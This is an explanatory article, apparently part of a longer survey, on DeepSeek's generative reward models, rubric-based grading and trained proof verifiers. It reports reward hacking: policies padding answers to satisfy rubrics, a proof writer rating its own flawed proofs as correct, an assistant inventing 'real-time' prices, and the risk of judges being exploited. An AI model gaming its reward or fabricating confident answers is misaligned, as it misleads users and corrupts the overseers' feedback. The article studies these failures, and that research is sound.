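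A short list has to be general, which is its main weakness. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) experimented with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that both general and specific principles have value. But neither that principle nor Anthropic's 16 would help much in choosing between two responses about Tribonacci numbers. Similarly, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, which a list written in advance is unlikely to mention.

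Criteria fitted to each query can also include the checks that rules already make. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary answer check is a rubric, or list of grading criteria, with one item, which is whether the answer matches the reference. Adding more items and weighting them extends the method to tasks where correctness has several parts. A developer can see which items a response met, which is more informative than a single overall score.

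### Criteria that nobody has approved

DeepSeek-GRM uses its criteria to score answers as soon as it writes them. The best evidence that this could be a problem comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,147 response pairs with criteria written by human experts. DeepSeek-V3.2, a later general-purpose model from DeepSeek, picked the better response 38.8% of the time without criteria, 57.8% with criteria it wrote itself and 84.9% with the human ones. Its own criteria helped much more than GPT-4o's had in DeepSeek's pilot, but its accuracy was still 27 points lower than with the human criteria.

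The gap was widest on safety, where V3.2 scored 31.3% with its own criteria and 95.0% with the human ones, although this part of the benchmark has only about 80 pairs. Models often wrote no criterion for when a response should refuse. Writing more criteria did not fix these omissions. Increasing the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32 slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy, from 48.0% to 46.8%.

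Bad criteria can even make the worse response win. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria favored a response that asked for the rate. The model's criteria checked the calculation instead, so a response that assumed a 3% rate won.

Zhang and colleagues tested other judges, not DeepSeek-GRM. Those judges wrote criteria from a prompt, without SPCT training, before seeing any responses. Zhang and colleagues also selected difficult pairs, often ones where the worse response was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests.

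Seeing the responses before writing criteria may help or hurt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that checklists improved when the model writing them was given candidate responses, since it could look for ways an answer might fail. Zhang and colleagues withheld responses from their human experts so that the experts wouldn't form a preference first and then choose criteria to justify it. DeepSeek's rule rewards both kinds of criteria equally when the verdict matches the label.

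Omissions become more serious when a policy trains on the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own fixed rubric. One of the two problems they found was that the grader gave credit for criteria the response hadn't met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

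The other problem remained even with the better grader. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly checked whether certain content was present, so adding content raised the score, and little in them penalized false or unnecessary claims. DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles for each judgment, which may make them harder for a policy to exploit than a fixed rubric, but a policy can still learn to exploit anything they regularly omit.

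DeepSeek's researchers recommend keeping people involved and describe methods like SPCT as a way to scale human oversight more efficiently, not reduce it. Written principles make oversight easier than a bare score would, since a reviewer can read a sample of judgments and spot a missing or strange criterion. But SPCT doesn't include such a review. People influence the judge through the preference labels, and a reviewer who dislikes a principle has no direct way to remove it from future judgments.

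Other researchers have combined criteria tailored to each case with rules that people can set in advance. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* added a universal requirement to address the request directly, after a policy learned to satisfy checklists with high-level overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adapts criteria to each comparison, but an explicit "meta-rubric" governs how the model writes them.

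Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, replaced freshly written criteria with a reusable bank. They had a model describe what separated the better response from the worse one in about 36,600 pairs, then trained a small network to choose six criteria from the bank for each new prompt, before any responses are available. On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own criteria, 82.8% with the bank and 83.1% with human-written criteria. The bank's score may be somewhat inflated because RubricBench takes some of its pairs from their training dataset, though they removed overlapping examples. People could review a finite bank like this before use, but Sun and colleagues built theirs without human-written criteria. The bank trailed the human criteria most on safety, where it scored 83.8% compared with 92.5%.

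## How DeepSeek-GRM performed, and what later DeepSeek models adopted

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-GRM on four benchmarks where the better response is known. RewardBench mixes chat, safety and reasoning questions. PPE Preference uses crowdsourced human preferences, while PPE Correctness uses pairs of answers to tasks that a program can check. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

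The main version of DeepSeek-GRM has 27 billion parameters and was trained from Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. For comparison, the researchers trained a scalar reward model from the same base on largely the same preference data. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each judge picked the better response, as of April 2025.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
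|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

DeepSeek-GRM needed both voting and the meta reward model to beat GPT-4o. With a single judgment, it scored only about a point higher overall than the scalar model, which did better on both PPE benchmarks, including the one based on human preferences. DeepSeek-GRM's clearest advantage was in recognizing harmful responses. It was right on 76.1% of RMB's harmlessness pairs, while the scalar model was right on 51.0%, barely better than guessing. The scalar model was slightly ahead on the helpfulness pairs.

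Even the one-point lead is uncertain, because the paper's figures for the scalar model are inconsistent. A RewardBench score is the average of four category scores. The scalar model's category scores average 87.1, but the paper lists its total as 81.7. A pairwise model has the reverse mismatch, with category scores that average 81.7 and a listed total of 87.1. The researchers seem to have swapped either the totals or the category scores. If they swapped the totals, the scalar model's overall score should be 70.0, the same as a single judgment from DeepSeek-GRM.

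DeepSeek-GRM was weakest on tasks with checkable answers. On the Python programming part of PPE Correctness it scored 50.1%, about chance, and 49.9% with 32 votes. Voting can't help when the individual judgments contain no information about which answer is right. When the model was given the correct answer, its score on all of PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. This fits DeepSeek's confidence in judges that have a reference answer, but open-ended tasks don't have one.

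### What the training and the votes added

Liu and colleagues also retrained the model with parts of the method removed. Without principles, its overall score fell from 69.9 to 67.5. Fine-tuning alone reached 68.8, so reinforcement learning added 1.1 points. A version that skipped the sampled judgments during fine-tuning scored 66.1 before reinforcement learning and 68.7 after it.

Leaving out the more than one million general instruction examples in the fine-tuning data had the largest effect, cutting the fine-tuned model's score from 68.8 to 63.3. Removing the math data unexpectedly lowered accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions from 78.3% to 70.4%. The researchers had created those math pairs by matching answers against a reference, so data made with a simple rule improved the model's judgment of conversations.

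The measured benefit of voting depends on the baseline. The paper reports that 32 votes score 3.1 points higher than one randomly sampled judgment, which scores 67.9. A developer who wants only one judgment can instead have the model choose the most likely token at each step, which scores 69.9. Compared with that baseline, 32 votes add 1.1 points, and adding the meta reward model brings the gain to 2.9.

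Most of that gain therefore comes from the meta reward model. Using only the judgment it rated highest of the 32 scored 71.5, better than counting all 32 votes. This also raised the judge's score on PPE Correctness from 60.4 to 65.2, close to the scalar model's 66.7, but lowered its RMB score from 69.7 to 65.2.

One possible explanation is that the meta reward model partly judges the responses itself. It is a scalar model that reads the query and responses along with the critique, so it could form its own estimate of which response is better and favor critiques that agree. In that case, some of the improvement comes from adding back the kind of model that DeepSeek-GRM was meant to replace, and the critiques explain less of the final score than they seem to. The experiments don't settle this. One simple test would be to hide the critique from the meta reward model and measure how much accuracy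 it loses.

### More samples or a larger model

Liu and colleagues concluded that sampling a small judge many times can work better than training a larger one. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 with 32 votes, while a version built on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.4 with a single judgment. When the meta reward model was added, the smaller model scored 89.8 with only eight samples.

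The comparison is uneven because the larger models had less training. DeepSeek lacked computing power, so it skipped reinforcement learning for them and fine-tuned them on only 50,000 sampled judgments. It fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model on 186,000, plus general data. Reinforcement learning then raised that model's RewardBench score from 84.5 to 86.0. The same 1.5-point gain would have taken the largest model to 89.9 with a single judgment. DeepSeek could also have sampled the largest model several times.

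Generating 32 judgments with the smaller model takes roughly 23 times as much computation as generating one with the larger model, if the judgments are equally long, because DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. But the smaller model needs much less memory, and it can produce its judgments in parallel, so the delay may be acceptable.

The researchers also tested R1 as a judge on 300 RewardBench questions. It scored 95.6% on reasoning, far above DeepSeek-GRM's 83.8%, but only 73.3% on safety, and its overall score of 84.9% was slightly lower than DeepSeek-GRM's. They took this as a sign that long chains of thought do little for general judging, though the evidence is weak because R1 had not been specifically trained as a judge. DeepSeek later made reasoning central to how V4 scores answers.

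### A failure that may be the label's fault

In one of the paper's failure examples, a user asked for a table of promising cryptocurrencies with real-time prices, then complained that the prices were wrong. In the first response, the assistant admits that it has no access to live data and explains how to look the prices up. In the second, it apologizes and lists "updated real-time prices". DeepSeek-GRM scored the first response 7 and the second 5. This counted as an error because the benchmark labels the second response as better.

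Unless the second model had a live data feed, it made the prices up, and most people would probably want a judge to rate the first, honest answer higher. DeepSeek-GRM did, which was arguably the right verdict, but it based this on the answer's guidance and clarity, not its honesty. It gave the most weight to the accuracy of the prices, and it wrongly rated the second response well on that principle.

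If this example had been in the training data, the judge would have received a reward of −1 for its verdict, and training would have pushed it toward preferring answers with invented prices. A few such labels would do little harm, but labels that consistently favored confident answers would teach the judge to reward fabrication.

Liu and colleagues examined ten errors from each benchmark. They disagreed with the label in a few cases, but more often the judge was wrong. Its principles were usually sound, but it couldn't apply them when a response was very complex, required expert knowledge or involved something like counting. It also sometimes weighted the principles incorrectly. The researchers suggest giving the judge tools such as a search engine and a code interpreter.

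*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to the criteria. An AI agent searches for relevant facts, constraints and common mistakes, and a model then turns the findings into requirements that a judge can check one by one. The paper argues that ordinary rubrics often miss the specialized knowledge that matters most, which distorts the reward. It reports strong results after training policies on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples. For the cryptocurrency question, such a search might have produced a criterion that penalizes invented prices.

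### No policy trained on the rewards

The biggest gap in the DeepSeek-GRM paper is that the researchers never trained a policy on the model's rewards. They left this for future work, noting that generative reward models are much slower than scalar ones. The benchmarks measure how well DeepSeek-GRM ranks existing responses, so they don't show whether a policy could learn to exploit its errors, as may have happened with R1's helpfulness reward model.

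A more accurate judge can still be exploited in training, as Huang and colleagues found with answer checkers and Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubric graders. Neither study used DeepSeek-GRM. To test how well it resists exploitation, DeepSeek could train one policy on DeepSeek-GRM's rewards and another on the scalar model's, then ask people to compare answers from different points in each run. DeepSeek promised in the paper to release the models openly, which would let outside researchers run the same test.

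### A trained verifier for proofs

In later math research, DeepSeek trained a policy against a judge that writes out its reasons. R1's training had left out proofs because no simple rule could check them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to check proofs.

They collected 17,503 problems that require proofs, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then predict the score. Its reward was

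1 − |predicted score − expert score|

provided the output followed the required format.

This rule has the same weakness as the one that trained DeepSeek-GRM, because it checks the verdict but not the reasons for it. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, invent a flaw to justify the score, and still earn the full reward. To address this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses, trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. An invented flaw then lowered the verifier's reward even when its verdict was right.

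The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted scores. The verifier had been trained to score well with the meta-verifier, so the true gain may be smaller. Still, the meta-verifier is a better check than DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model, because it learned from people's assessments of the reasoning, while the meta reward model learned only whether a verdict matched the label.

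The researchers then used the verifier's score as the reward for a proof-writing model. At first, this model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. So they required it to assess each proof after writing it, and changed the reward to

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment)

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the model gets nothing for rating it perfect but can get 0.24 for accurately explaining what is wrong. For a proof scored 0.5, falsely rating it perfect earns at most 0.50, while a good, honest assessment earns 0.62. A correct proof with a good assessment earns 1. As long as the verifier can spot the errors, the model always earns more by assessing a flawed proof honestly than by rating it perfect.

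As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the researchers kept retraining the verifier. To label each new proof, they ran the verifier many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any problems it reported. If enough analyses held up, the proof got the lowest score they supported. If no run found a real problem, it got a score of 1. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but a flawed proof would enter the next round's training data labeled as correct if both the verifier and meta-verifier missed its error.

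Mathematicians graded the model's final proofs, and their grades are the best evidence that the policy had not simply learned to fool the verifier. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the top human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model kept a pool of 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs.

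DeepSeek had avoided learned rewards for reasoning in R1 partly because retraining them takes extra resources. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, it did the retraining and got a reward that stayed reliable, at least for olympiad-style math. But proofs are a favorable case, because experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. People disagree much more about what makes a good essay or good advice.

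### V4 as its own judge

DeepSeek extended written judgments to general tasks in V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases to reward answers to tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced scalar reward models like those it used for R1 with a generative reward model that scores the policy's answers, and it prepares the training data with rubrics.

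V4's policy is also its reward model, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train it jointly to write answers and to judge them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3 already giving itself feedback on open-ended questions, but DeepSeek trains V4 specifically to judge. *DeepSeek-V4* says this design produces "highly robust scoring", because the judge can draw on the model's reasoning, and needs only a small set of human annotations. The paper gives no measurements to support either claim.

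The design could remove the need to keep retraining a separate judge, since a shared network improves at both tasks at once. But it also means the judge probably has the same blind spots as the policy. If the model has learned something false, it may include it in an answer and then grade that answer as accurate. The early proof writer in *DeepSeekMath-V2* graded its own proofs too highly, and correcting that took a separate verifier trained on expert grades. DeepSeek does not explain what provides this correction for V4, though the human annotations presumably help.

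V4's final training stage could spread such errors. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, each with its own rewards, for areas such as math, coding and following instructions. It then trains a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the single model writes. This final stage replaced reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. The final model no longer learns directly from rewards in this stage, but if a specialist has learned to exploit its judge, the final model can learn to do the same by imitating it.

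DeepSeek's internal comparisons suggest that V4 does well on tasks without a checkable answer. The larger version, V4-Pro, beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 65% of 1,349 Chinese business-writing tasks and lost on 32%. On 667 subjective search questions, it beat V3.2 on 28%, lost on 11% and tied on the rest. V4-Pro is also larger than V3.2 and has new pretraining, so we can't tell from these results how much the new rewards contributed.

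It is also unclear how much DeepSeek-GRM influenced V4. Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to judge responses against written criteria. Liu and colleagues had suggested writing principles in advance and storing them with each query, which resembles V4's rubric-guided data. Five of their paper's eight authors are also on V4's author list. But neither *DeepSeek-V4* nor *DeepSeekMath-V2* cites the paper or mentions SPCT, and *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't say whether V4's judge writes new principles, takes votes or uses a meta reward model.

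Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and attributed its gains over V4-Pro to new pretraining methods and "larger-scale RL post-training" (DeepSeek, 2026). If that training included tasks without checkable answers, the policy had more opportunity to learn to exploit flaws in its judge than R1 had in its 400 steps.
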